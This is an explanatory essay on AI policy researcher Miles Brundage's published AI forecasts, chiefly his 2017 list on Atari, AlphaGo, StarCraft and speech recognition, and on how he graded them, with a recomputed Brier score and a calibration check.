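# Miles Brundage's dated AI forecasts and how he graded them

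## Why Brundage put forecasts on record, and his informal predictions from 2013 to 2016

In January 2017, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published a list of forecasts about AI for the coming year, each with a percentage for how sure he was. A year later he publicly graded the list himself. In December 2024 he made a bet with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, about what AI systems will be able to do at the end of 2027. He had also made looser predictions for several years before the 2017 list, most of them on Twitter, which he found and reviewed when he wrote it.

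He was 29 that winter. According to ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence* (2017), he was an AI policy research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute while finishing a PhD at Arizona State University. He joined OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, in 2018 and left in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased about the industry. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that argues that AI companies should have outside audits and shouldn't, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) put it, "grade their own homework".

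In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) explained that he kept the deadlines short because he could learn from the results soon and because short-range forecasts seemed more likely to be reliable. He also thought the subject was neglected, because most AI papers were aimed at making some system a bit better and few examined how much of the past improvement had come from hardware, algorithms or data. In the post that opened the exercise, *My AI Forecasts--Past, Present, and Future* (4 January 2017), he said he wanted to keep himself honest, find out how predictable AI progress is, and get other people to make forecasts too.

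In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) asked Brundage whether he was trying to predict what would happen and when. Brundage said that wasn't exactly his aim. He wanted to understand what was plausible, and he thought confident prediction was very difficult. In his 2024 post, he recalled that he used to tell effective altruists, who try to do good by the most cost-effective means, that forecasting wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, since many sensible policies don't depend on the exact timeline. He had since changed his mind because he thought that most policymakers won't act unless the situation looks urgent to them, and that somebody has to show credibly that it is.

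### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Brundage's thinking behind the forecasts goes back to *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015), a workshop paper he wrote as a student. In it, he complained that people arguing about mass unemployment or runaway machine intelligence relied on theories of AI progress too vague to test. He wanted models with explicit inputs. You can learn little about the field's progress from a high score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) unless you know what machine the system ran on, what data it learned from and how much human help it had.

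Faster hardware lets the same algorithm perform better, and it lets researchers run more experiments, so they find better algorithms sooner. Some software advances are ways to use more machines at once. Better code and better chips each shorten the time a fixed task takes. Brundage cited an analysis by Katja Grace, which found that in several domains algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much to improvement as hardware did.

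A result shows more progress if nobody had to hand-tune the system to get it, and anyone trying to anticipate progress should account for the amount of research effort going in. Brundage suggested speaking of "states of the art", since the best result on an ordinary computer and the best on the world's largest cluster are different records.

All this is sensible, but the paper has no equations or forecasts, and Brundage left the size of each effect to later work. Those sizes are hard to estimate. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers to imagine the past decade with only half of each input. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least, though they disagreed widely and considered every input substantial. These are opinions, a kind of evidence Brundage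 trusted less.

He trusted it less because of what he had read on technology forecasting. Quantitative forecasts generally did better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts better than long-term ones. In AI, according to work by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, predictions from a model generally beat predictions from intuition. The model can be as simple as trend extrapolation, which means extending a line or curve fitted to past measurements. Early in 2016 Brundage summarized the lesson as "naive models often beat no models".

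### How to score a forecast

A confidence level is the probability a forecaster gives to a statement being true by its deadline. To resolve the forecast is to decide, after the deadline, whether it came true. The Brier score then measures how far off the forecaster was:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the statement came true and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. Suppose somebody says 80%. If the thing happens, the gap is .2 and its square is .04. If it doesn't, the gap is .8 and the square is .64, sixteen times as bad. Zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets .25 whatever happens. (Brundage's 2017 list came out at .22 by his own reckoning.)

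Because the gap is squared, you can't improve your expected score by stating a probability higher or lower than the one you believe. If the real chance is q and you state p, your expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Even a good forecaster can't get near zero on uncertain questions. Someone who always says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, averages .16.

That second person is well calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often such forecasts come true. Zou, Xiao and colleagues check it in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* by plotting one against the other. This takes many forecasts, because a well-calibrated person who makes ten forecasts at 80% could easily get anywhere from six to ten right. A person can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gives 50% on every coin toss is perfectly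 calibrated and still scores .25.

The forecasts on which Brundage used the most data concern Atari. Researchers take a learning algorithm, train a fresh copy of it on each of about 49 to 57 old Atari video games with the same settings throughout, and see how well it plays. Points in one game don't compare with points in another, so they convert them to a human-normalised score, on which random play is 0% and a professional game tester is 100%:

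Human-normalised score = 100 × (system − random) / (tester − random)

If random play earns 200 points and the tester 1,200, a system with 2,200 points scores 200%. The median over all the games is usually a better summary than the mean, because an extremely high score on one game can raise the mean a lot. In February 2016 Brundage put the median well above 100% and the mean at around 600%. That spring he extended both trends on a graph, and the 2017 list builds on that graph.

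### What he found in his own tweets

To see how he had done so far, Brundage downloaded all his tweets and searched them for words beginning with "forecast", "predict", "extrapolat" and "expect", and for "state of the art" and its abbreviation SOTA. He described the method and results in *My AI Forecasts--Past, Present, and Future (Supplement)*, also dated 4 January 2017. He thought he had found most of his forecasts, but said he might have missed a few and had made others outside Twitter. He left out tweets he found extremely vague or uninteresting.

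The gap may be wider than he acknowledged. The first prediction on his list begins "My bet is", and the one about DeepMind's plans for 2015 begins "In 2015 I think", but neither contains any of the search terms. He evidently found them another way, perhaps through later tweets that use the word "prediction". He could easily have missed a forecast in everyday wording that he never mentioned again, and people mention their correct forecasts more readily than their wrong ones.

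The "bet" was about the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. In June 2013 Brundage named three favourites for the first round, which took place in simulation: Carnegie Mellon University, one of the NASA-related teams, and the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida. IHMC came first of 28, a team related to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory came fifth, and Carnegie Mellon apparently missed the top six. Three random picks would include two or more of the top six about 11% of the time, so Brundage did better than guessing, although "one of the NASA-related teams" gave him more than one team to be right about. He also had inside knowledge, because he had watched the IHMC team prepare, and his biography lists an internship there. He backed IHMC again that December and in the 2015 finals. It came second both times, and he declined to take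 much credit.

On 1 January 2015, Brundage wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, would probably show some "mind blowing learning thing" that year in a 3D world, or at least in a 2D world much richer than Atari. He added the same day that he wouldn't be stunned if it came in 2016 instead, but that if it hadn't happened by then, his model was very wrong. He later counted a DeepMind paper from early 2016, in which a system learned to act in a 3D environment called Labyrinth, and judged that his prediction "basically happened a bit later" than he expected. A stricter judge would mark the 2015 prediction false and the 2016 fallback true, though "mind blowing" may be too vague to grade.

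Five days later, he made the best prediction of the batch, tweeting that DeepMind would probably make big progress on Go in 2015 or 2016. He had seen a late-2014 paper, co-written by DeepMind researchers, in which neural networks showed early promise at the game. By October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion.

Other predictions were wrong, trivial or hard to grade. Brundage had assumed that DeepMind would move from older video games to newer ones, and guessed that by 2016 it would have mastered many hard games from around 2000. DeepMind instead kept publishing on Atari and built new environments of its own, and Brundage called the forecast "misguided and vague". He dismissed as banal his prediction that DeepMind would someday do something besides games. He could find no way to measure whether 2016 had made the broad usefulness of speech recognition clear, as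 he had predicted.

These tweets can't be graded with a Brier score because almost none of them gave a numerical confidence level. Brundage considered assigning confidence levels after the fact, perhaps by asking other people to do it. He settled for including them in his next set of forecasts and publishing those forecasts in blog posts, where he could find them again.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

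One forecast from those years did have numbers. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0, and was due to play Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the great players of his time, in March 2016. Just before the match, CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* reported that AI researchers had not expected such a program for another ten years or so. Brundage disputed this in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published on 28 February 2016. He argued that nobody had polled the experts properly and that some had been far less pessimistic. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, had told him a year earlier that superhuman Go was five years away at most.

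He then applied the argument of his 2015 paper to AlphaGo, concluding that a good part of the leap came from resources and that people should be somewhat less amazed by the algorithm. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, the graphics chips used to run neural networks, which was far more hardware than any earlier Go program he knew of had used. The team had 15 to 20 people and a large collection of human games to train the program on. He read DeepMind's data as showing that AlphaGo with a single GPU would have been only slightly stronger than the best existing programs.

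Brundage also extrapolated from the same data. DeepMind had published estimated Elo ratings for AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, at two seconds per move (a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four). More hardware alone raised the program's rating from around 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional one. Brundage plotted rating against number of GPUs and extended the line to the rough equivalent of five minutes per move, which was closer to the conditions of the Lee match and 150 times as much time, or about seven more doublings. The extended line reached about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. This assumed that extra hardware would keep helping as much at higher levels as it had at lower ones, and Brundage said that it might not.

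Equal ratings mean an even match, so the extrapolation alone gave AlphaGo about a 50% chance of winning. Brundage went higher because DeepMind was still improving the program and had hired Fan Hui to help, and because its head, Demis Hassabis, seemed confident. In a Facebook comment on 1 March, he gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and put 90% on whoever won doing so by 4–1 or 5–0. He repeated both figures on Twitter in the middle of the match.

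AlphaGo won 4–1, according to University of Alberta's *UAlberta-spawned AlphaGo program takes on world's top player*. That gives Brier scores of .12 for the first forecast and .01 for the second, which put a 90% chance on one side winning at least four of the five games. Between equal players, that happens only 37.5% of the time. For it to happen 90% of the time, the stronger side has to win almost 90% of individual games. Brundage was in effect saying that the two were probably far apart in skill, but that he wasn't sure which was better. This fits his observation that hardware had taken AlphaGo through a huge range of human skill levels, which suggested to him that humans occupy a fairly narrow band.

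This was only one match, and Lee had also expected a lopsided score, but in his own favour. Brundage later thought that his reasoning had been right but that he deserved little credit, because many people had picked AlphaGo and he hadn't been very sure.

### Two predictions he had to leave open

In January 2017 it was too early to grade two of the predictions from January 2016. The last post on that blog, the 2018 review, also came before either deadline, so the blog has no grade for them.

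On 15 January 2016, Brundage tweeted that it seemed "not too crazy" to project neural networks training 100 times faster in three years. A year later he made the прediction more specific: new hardware and algorithms would match early 2016 results in a hundredth of the wall-clock time on at least eight of ten image recognition and language processing benchmarks suggested by experts. He called this a rough guess, less well supported than his Atari forecasts.

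The available evidence from before early 2019 is indirect. In May 2018 OpenAI published an analysis of compute, the amount of computation that goes into training or running a system. According to *On AI and Compute*, OpenAI found that compute in the biggest projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, while ordinary computing power had doubled every 18 months to two years under Moore's Law, the long-run trend in chips. Over three years, compute grows about 1,200-fold at the faster rate and three- or fourfold at the slower one.

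The 1,200-fold growth in total compute doesn't show that Brundage was right, because laboratories can spend extra compute on bigger models that take just as long to train. Ordinary chip progress fell far short of a factor of 100, so a further factor of 25 or more had to come from specialised chips, better algorithms and more machines working in parallel. His restated forecast doesn't limit the number of machines, so buying more of them counts, which makes the forecast likelier than it sounds. The forecast remains unresolved without actual training times on the ten benchmarks.

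The other prediction, of 8 January 2016, was that massive progress in AI within about ten years was now "plausible enough to plan for". Brundage also expected "human-level AI" to look increasingly like a poor threshold, with machines long past it in many domains. The deadline fell in January 2026, and the progress was massive by any ordinary reading of the word. In 2017, Brundage had listed fluent, all-purpose natural language among the things he was sure AI would still lack at the end of that year. By 2024, OpenAI was offering GPT-4o, which had that ability, free to anyone with an account. Forecasters who knew the field also underestimated progress. *Forecasting AI (Overview)* describes a contest on machine learning benchmarks in which the original forecasters underpredicted progress in the second year, as they had before.

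It is unclear how much credit Brundage deserves for this, because he attached no confidence level. "Plausible enough to plan for" could mean a probability of 20% or 80%. If progress had stalled in 2017, he could still have said that the planning had been reasonable.

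## The 2017 forecasts and what happened

A year after his post of 4 January 2017, Brundage graded the forecasts in it. He counted 13, marked seven true and four false, and left two ungraded. He asked two researchers for help with the harder calls. Marc Bellemare, lead author of the paper that introduced the standard Atari benchmark, advised on the Atari forecasts. Sebastian Ruder advised on transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on one task to help it with another. Brundage judged the forecasts by how things stood at the end of 2017, except where the table gives another date.

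| Forecast | Confidence | Verdict | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True | Ape-X, a DeepMind system, reached 434% |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True | The same result |
| Best mean Atari score of 1500–4000% | 60% | True | A DeepMind paper with means above 1500% |
| A system matches the Atari score of A3C, a 2016 algorithm, with 5% of the data | 70% | True | The learning curve of Rainbow, another DeepMind system |
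| Mean and median above 120% in Labyrinth, DeepMind's 3D environment | 60% | True | Mean of 165%, median of 133.5% |
| Score above 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | No system did it reliably |
| Something "really impressive" in transfer learning | 70% | False | Ruder doubted that experts would agree on any one achievement |
| Either of two named 2016 methods helps with that | 60% | Not graded | Moot once the forecast above had failed |
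| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | Noise, accents and overlapping speakers still caused trouble |
| A top-three bot in the annual StarCraft AI tournament uses deep learning | 60% | False | The best such bot came fourth |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True | Ke Jie, a top professional, lost 3–0 |
| No broadly human-level AI | 95% | True | Nothing in 2017 cast doubt on it |
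| An AI beats a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018 | 50% | Too soon | The deadline was a year away |

### Lines drawn through Atari scores

On 23 April 2016 Brundage posted a graph of the best mean and median Atari scores so far. He extended each with a straight line, which adds the same number of points every year, and with an exponential curve, which multiplies the score by the same factor each year. In May he tweeted that the median would be "in the vicinity of 190-250%" by the end of 2016, assuming it would land between the line and the curve. He did this by eye and without error bars.

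That winter he added results from two new DeepMind papers to the graph. One was near the bottom of his range and the other near the top, and Brundage judged the forecast "fairly accurate". That judgment depends on whether scores from systems tuned separately for each game count. In the 2018 review he put the 2016 record at about 150% without such tuning and about 250% with it, so only the tuned score is in his range.

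Scores also depend on how the game starts. Some tests begin with a few idle moves ("no-op starts"), and others begin from a position that a human expert had reached, which is usually harder. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists the tuned system UNREAL at 250% from human starts but 331% from no-op starts, which Brundage's tweet had specified. The best untuned 2016 system in the paper's comparison scored 172%. The 331% is above his range and the 172% is below it. He was right that scores would keep climbing quickly, but his forecast may have counted as a hit partly because test conditions were mixed.

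For 2017, he thought the median was starting to look exponential. He forecast 300–500%, with continued linear growth at the bottom of the range and a moderate exponential at the top, and gave 60% probability to the upper half. Means had grown faster than even the steeper of his two curves, and the latest was 877%, so he allowed for a faster exponential and forecast a very wide range of 1500–4000%. The record mean would have to grow between 1.7-fold and 4.6-fold in a year to land in that range.

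Rainbow, released in October 2017, combined several recent improvements to DeepMind's original Atari algorithm and reached a median of 223%, well short of what he needed. Ape-X came next. It runs 360 copies of a game at once, each on its own processor core. The copies send their experiences to a shared memory, ranked by how far off the network's predictions were, and a single learner on a GPU trains mostly on the worst-predicted ones. The copies switch to the learner's latest network every few seconds. Ape-X reached a median of 434%, which settled both median forecasts.

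From human starts, though, Ape-X scored only 358%, which would make the 400–500% forecast false. Brundage admitted that he had forgotten to specify some aspects of how to evaluate the Atari forecasts. No-op starts are the natural reading because he was extending his 2016 extrapolation, but the 2017 wording doesn't rule out human starts.

### Bellemare's objection

Bellemare agreed that Ape-X had the best results available, but objected that comparing it with earlier systems was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than progress in the technology. He thought that none of the forecast milestones would have been met if systems were compared on equal compute, although there had been significant progress on most of them.

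According to Horgan and colleagues, Ape-X used 22.8 billion frames (single images of play) per game, 114 times as many as Rainbow's 200 million. It ran on 376 processor cores and one GPU, while Rainbow used one GPU, but it finished in five days instead of ten. The researchers also trained Ape-X on six games with 8 to 256 copies playing. Scores rose with the number of copies even though the learner made the same number of updates each time, so having more experience to choose from was enough to improve them. That supports Bellemare's view, though he also saw a case for getting these methods to work on large distributed systems, which itself takes some ingenuity.

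Brundage conceded most of the point. He kept the verdicts because the forecasts as written had no limit on compute, but warned that without this caveat a reader might overestimate the progress. He also guessed, though nobody had shown it, that Rainbow could have passed 300% with a longer run or a few more additions.

Brundage had made the same objection in his 2015 paper and again about AlphaGo, so he could hardly have dismissed it. If he had applied it when he wrote the forecasts, and predicted the best score on a fixed amount of compute, both median forecasts would have failed, with a score of 223%.

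### Whether the mean really passed 1500%

For the mean-score forecast, Brundage cited *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017) as an example. In that paper, Fortunato, Azar and colleagues added random noise to a network's weights and let the network learn how much noise to keep. A system that explores this way plays in a consistently different style for a while, whereas the usual method inserts single random moves. The version online in January 2018 reported a mean of 1908% for their best noisy system and 2102% for the same system without the noise. Both are well above 1500%, so his verdict was right on the evidence he had.

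It was a fragile sort of evidence. Two of the 57 games, Atlantis and Video Pinball, supplied about 1,600 of those 1,908 points. In a revised version of the paper, Fortunato and colleagues report means of only 633% with the noise and 524% without it, which are lower than the 877% that Brundage had started from. (Their medians, 172% and 132%, were never near the record.)

Ape-X's scores provide a second check. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) lists them game by game, alongside those of random play and a human. Converted to the human-normalised scale, Ape-X's scores on the first twelve games in alphabetical order average about 1,640%. It scores nearly 5,800% on Atlantis and slightly below random play on Bowling. These are only twelve of the 57 games, but the forecast probably still holds after the revision. It then depends on the same heavy use of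 compute as the median forecasts.

### Learning the same games from less data

The fourth Atari forecast was about learning speed. It limits the data a system can use, so a bigger computer doesn't help directly. UNREAL learned about ten times as fast as A3C. Brundage predicted that some system would learn twice as fast as UNREAL, matching A3C's score with 5% of the data A3C had used. He called this conservative because UNREAL had made a much bigger jump in a single paper.

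Grading the forecast was awkward because researchers rarely reported how well a system was playing partway through training. Brundage checked the graph of Rainbow's progress at 5% of its 200 million frames and saw that the curve was already above A3C's final score. He was using 5% of Rainbow's data, though the forecast was strictly about 5% of A3C's.

Bellemare compared Rainbow with A3C, so he needed to know how many frames A3C had used. He assumed 320 million, the number Fortunato and colleagues used in their own A3C training. On that assumption, Rainbow needed 7–8% of A3C's data and narrowly missed the target. But he couldn't find the 320 million figure in the original A3C paper. When he compared A3C's published score with a learning curve in the UNREAL paper, he estimated about a billion frames. That fits the training setup reported for A3C, in which 16 cores ran for four days at 180 frames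 a second each, for a total of almost exactly a billion frames.

Five per cent of a billion is 50 million frames, and Rainbow needed far fewer, so Bellemare changed his answer to yes. The two men still seem to have read the graph differently. Brundage thought Rainbow passed A3C within 10 million frames, while Bellemare's 7–8% of 320 million is 22 to 26 million. Both figures are below 50 million, so the difference would matter only if the baseline were 320 million frames, which would make the limit 16 million.

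### Scores that were already close

For Labyrinth and Montezuma's Revenge, Brundage looked at how well the best systems performed and guessed that they would soon improve slightly. He defined superhuman as a score above 120% for both.

In Labyrinth, UNREAL already had a median of 92% and a mean of 87%. During 2017 DeepMind combined it with population-based training, which trains many copies at once and keeps replacing the weak ones with altered versions of the strong ones. Brundage removed two tasks that only the new paper covered and recalculated over the 13 shared tasks, which gave a median of 133.5% and a mean of 165%. He could have counted these as two correct forecasts, but he had listed them as one and left it that way.

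He was more confident about Montezuma's Revenge, at 70%, but he was wrong. In this game the player has to make a long, exact sequence of moves to reach a key in the first room before scoring anything, so a system that learns from points has almost nothing to learn from. Some systems already scored nearly 75% as high as the professional tester, the level DeepMind counted as human. After making the forecast, Brundage noticed that one run in a 2016 paper by Bellemare had scored well above 120%, which would have made the forecast true before he wrote it. Other runs of the same system with different random seeds didn't repeat the result. He hadn't specified whether he meant the average or the best run, but researchers normally report averages, so he marked the forecast false.

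A near-miss score was weaker evidence in Montezuma's Revenge than in Labyrinth. The Labyrinth score is an average over 13 tasks, so it can rise when a system gets slightly better at many of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a system that can't find the next room stays stuck, even if it has an occasional lucky run.

The forecast came true in 2018. In May, *Observe and Look Further* (2018) presented Ape-X DQfD, a version of Ape-X that also learns from recordings of an expert player and that completed the game's first level. In October, OpenAI published a method that needs no recordings and rewards a system for reaching places it hasn't seen before. The method averaged about 8,000 points, roughly 170% of the human score. Grace (2020) noted in *Atari early* that DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games by April 2020.

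### Experts, hot fields and plain judgement

Brundage had the least evidence for his forecasts about transfer learning and speech recognition, and both failed. He had expected a "really impressive" achievement in transfer learning largely because people were excited about it in 2016. Any of four things would have counted: a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, a keynote talk at a major machine learning conference, widespread coverage in the technology press, or the agreement of seven out of ten experts. He relied on Ruder, who thought most experts would see significant progress but would struggle to agree on a particular achievement. Brundage concluded that transfer learning was a harder problem than he had realised.

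He was about a year early. In January 2018 Ruder and Jeremy Howard published a method for training a network on general text and then adapting it to a specific task. That October Google released BERT, which used the same broad approach and set records on eleven language tasks. It is unlikely that seven in ten experts were unimpressed by BERT. Brundage had been focusing on games and on Universe, OpenAI's collection of game and web environments, rather than on language.

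For his speech recognition forecast, Brundage trusted an expert who was optimistic. His test was whether machines would beat people on most recognised benchmarks, for example seven out of ten suggested by experts. When he graded the forecast, he didn't ask any experts for benchmarks. He instead judged the broader claim in the heading, that speech recognition was "essentially solved", which was plainly false. He also mentioned new claims of superhuman results on some benchmarks, so the result on the narrower test might have been closer than his verdict suggests.

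Brundage suspected that more data would help, but datasets had only about 20,000 hours of transcribed speech, and he thought it might take a few hundred thousand hours to find out. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours, and reported that its accuracy and robustness approached those of human transcribers. On the broad reading, his forecast was too early by nearly five years, if not more.

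The StarCraft forecast was the closest miss. StarCraft is a strategy game in which players build armies in real time and can see only part of the map. The bots in its competitions had mostly relied on hand-written rules, but early work at the University of Alberta suggested that deep learning could help. Brundage titled his forecast "StarCraft progress via deep learning" and specifically predicted that one of the top three bots in the tournament would use it. None of them did, though the fourth-placed bot did. There had also been progress on parts of the game, which would have satisfied the title, but he graded himself on the tournament result.

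Brundage said he would be surprised if anything very similar to the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol were "ever defeated in a 5 game match by a human". Ke Jie's match in May 2017 had only three games, and DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition, so nobody played the kind of match that could have proved him wrong. He later called this forecast a freebie, though he thought it had been less obvious in January 2017, when Lee's one win was still recent. He also called his forecast that there would be no human-level AI a freebie, and he included it because he wanted to make some confident forecasts.

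### AlphaStar and the StarCraft bet

In his remaining forecast, Brundage gave AI a 50% chance of beating a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He picked it partly because it was more interesting than some of the others. He thought better learning methods, more hardware and more researchers might be enough, but that winning might equally require a long-term breakthrough. He also said he didn't know how best to measure success, because such a match could take many forms.

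DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in private matches in December 2018. It beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0 on 12 December and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) 5–0 on 19 December. Both wins came before Brundage's deadline of 31 December, but DeepMind didn't announce them until 24 January 2019.

Players and researchers argued about whether the matches had been fair. AlphaStar could see the whole visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. It averaged fewer actions per minute than a professional, but in battles it acted in bursts with a speed and precision that no human could match. All the games were on one map, and both sides used the same type of army, which TLO didn't normally play. On the day of the announcement, MaNa beat a newer version that had to use the camera.

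None of this makes the forecast false as Brundage wrote it, because he required only that a professional lose to an AI and set no conditions on map, camera or speed. Someone who thinks a fair match was implied would say the forecast came true ten months late, in October 2019, when DeepMind reported that a version with a camera view and tighter limits on its actions had reached the game's top league. Reasonable graders can be unsure about this. In a 2023 post for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, one writer graded AI experts' 2016 forecasts, then revised the verdict on the StarCraft question after publication. That change and another revised verdict moved the experts' Brier score from .19 to .21.

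Brundage had also bet on the forecast, and in the 2018 review he linked to a tweet about the bet by the user ArtirKel. The delay between the match and the announcement matters more to the bet than the camera does. Anyone settling it on 31 December 2018 would have ruled against Brundage, because there was no public evidence of an AI victory. If the terms went by the date of play, they would have had to reverse that ruling in January.

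## How Brundage scored himself, and whether the score holds up

After grading the forecasts, Brundage used an online calculator to combine them into one number, and he included the calculation in his post so that readers could try variations. The calculation has 12 terms, listed here in his order, and uses 1 for a forecast that came true and 0 for one that didn't.

| Forecast | Confidence | Outcome | Squared gap |
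|---|---|---|---|
| Median Atari score of 300–500% | .80 | 1 | .0400 |
| Median Atari score of 400–500% | .60 | 1 | .1600 |
| Mean Atari score of 1500–4000% | .60 | 1 | .1600 |
| No human-level AI | .95 | 1 | .0025 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | .70 | 0 | .4900 |
| Labyrinth | .60 | 1 | .1600 |
| Transfer learning | .70 | 0 | .4900 |
| Named methods help with transfer learning | .60 | 0 | .3600 |
| Speech recognition | .60 | 0 | .3600 |
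| AlphaGo unbeaten | .90 | 1 | .0100 |
| StarCraft tournament | .60 | 0 | .3600 |
| Atari learning with 5% of the data | .70 | 1 | .0900 |
| Total | | | 2.6825 |

Dividing 2.6825 by 12 gives .2235, which rounds to the .22 Brundage reported. But the sum includes a 60% forecast about named methods that shouldn't be there. Brundage marked it "N/A" and wrote that it wouldn't count towards his score, because it only applied if something impressive happened in transfer learning. His formula has three failed terms at 60%, but he marked only two 60% forecasts false. Without the extra term, the score is 2.3225/11, or .211.

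The slip made his record look slightly worse than it was. He could also have kept the forecast and scored it as a 42% prediction (70% × 60%) that both things would happen, which would give a score of .208.

Brundage called his result better than chance, "but barely", because he took .25 to be the score for random forecasting. That is the score for saying 50% every time. Picking confidence levels at random does worse, averaging .33, as the forecasting website Metaculus notes in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. If all 11 of Brundage's statements had been coin flips, his confidence levels would have averaged .307, and he would have scored .211 or better about one time in eight. So he probably knew something about the questions, though the evidence is modest.

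Brundage called two of his forecasts, on human-level AI and AlphaGo, freebies. The other nine have an average score of .257, slightly worse than he would have got by giving every forecast a 50% probability.

### Was he well calibrated?

Brundage explained the Brier score by quoting Wikipedia's statement that a lower score means better calibration. Hoessly (2026) lists this interpretation as a common mistake in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. A forecaster can get a low score just because the outcomes were nearly certain, so calibration needs a separate check.

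| Confidence | Forecasts | Expected to come true | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 70% | 3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 80%, 90% and 95% | 3 | 2.65 | 3 |
| All | 11 | 7.75 | 7 |

His average confidence was 70% and 64% of the forecasts came true. He was a little overconfident overall, by less than one forecast.

A perfectly calibrated person who gave the same 11 confidence levels would score .193 on average. A forecast at confidence p adds p(1 − p) to the sum on average, which is .24 at 60% and .21 at 70%, and .193 is the mean of these values over all 11 forecasts. The actual score would vary with luck. Each term has a variance of p(1 − p)(2p − 1)², so if the forecasts were independent, the standard deviation of the whole score would be .050.

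Brundage's .211 is .35 standard deviations worse than .193. That distance is the z-value in Spiegelhalter's z-test, a standard calibration test that *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) derives from the Brier score. Evidence of bad calibration normally requires a z-value of about 2. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score as badly as he did, or worse, nearly four times in ten.

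Always saying 50% would score .25, which is also within one standard deviation of .211. Eleven forecasts are too few to show that he was badly calibrated, or to show clearly that he did better than someone who always says 50%. He would have needed around 35 independent forecasts with the same mix of confidence levels for the gap between .193 and .25 to reach two standard deviations.

The 11 forecasts were not all independent, because Ape-X's median score settled two of them. That overlap alone raises the standard deviation only to .052. The five forecasts about Atari are probably a bigger problem, since a good or bad year for Atari research could shift several of them together. Nobody can estimate the size of that effect from one year's results.

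### How much depends on the verdicts

Several of the verdicts were close or disputed. Reversing the verdict on a forecast made at confidence p changes the score by (2p − 1)/11, which is about .018 for a 60% forecast, .036 for a 70% forecast and .055 for an 80% forecast. These are large changes for a score only .039 below .25.

| Change to the verdicts | Score |
|---|---|
| None | .211 |
| Montezuma's Revenge counts as true on its best single run | .175 |
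| The StarCraft tournament forecast counts as true | .193 |
| The mean Atari forecast fails | .229 |
| The learning-speed forecast fails | .248 |
| All three Atari score forecasts fail on equal compute | .302 |

Bellemare's objection about compute would change the score the most. It would reverse three verdicts, including one on a forecast Brundage made with 80% confidence, and leave him with roughly the score he could expect if each statement had been equally likely to turn out true or false. So .211 is a fair grade for how well he predicted record scores, but a generous one for how well he predicted improvement in the algorithms.

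The second decimal place of Brundage's Brier score means very little, because the score depends heavily on how strictly he judged a few forecasts. He knew that he had been charitable about the Atari scores and stricter about StarCraft and Montezuma's Revenge, and he hoped he had been reasonably objective on average. If he had given himself the benefit of the doubt on StarCraft and Montezuma's Revenge too, his score would have been .157. If he had instead marked the three Atari score forecasts and the learning-speed forecast false, and kept his strict verdicts elsewhere, it would have been .338.

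One disputed forecast, about beating a StarCraft professional, barely affects the score. Brundage gave it 50%, so it adds .25 to the sum however AlphaStar's matches are judged, and including it changes the score from .211 to .214.

### His errors and what he made of them

Brundage thought he could learn more from his errors than from the overall score. All four failed forecasts had predicted progress that didn't arrive in time. He connected this to Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He didn't think he should change his views radically, though, and gave two reasons.

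One was that some of his forecasts had no upper limit. He had said that scores on Labyrinth and Montezuma's Revenge would exceed 120%, so faster progress than he expected could not have proved him wrong. This is a good point, and it applies to more forecasts than the two he named. Seven of the 11 could fail only if AI did worse than he expected, and all four failures were among those seven, so all four had to be overestimates.

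The number of failures is more informative than their direction. Brundage's confidence levels implied that about 4.8 of the seven forecasts would come true, and three did. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about one time in seven, so this is only weak evidence of over-optimism. Brundage also accepted that the missing upper limits didn't explain everything.

His other reason was that underestimating AI progress is riskier than overestimating it. Most of what people should do if they expect rapid progress, such as more safety and policy research or better social safety nets, would be worth doing anyway, so he preferred to err slightly on the high side. This is a good argument for preparing for things that may not happen, but a weaker one for publishing a higher probability. Readers who want a safety margin can add their own, but they can't remove one they don't know about. If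 Brundage believes 55% and writes 70%, a policymaker who is already cautious will allow for the same risk twice. He seems to have recognized this problem, since he said he would try to move towards a more calibrated estimate.

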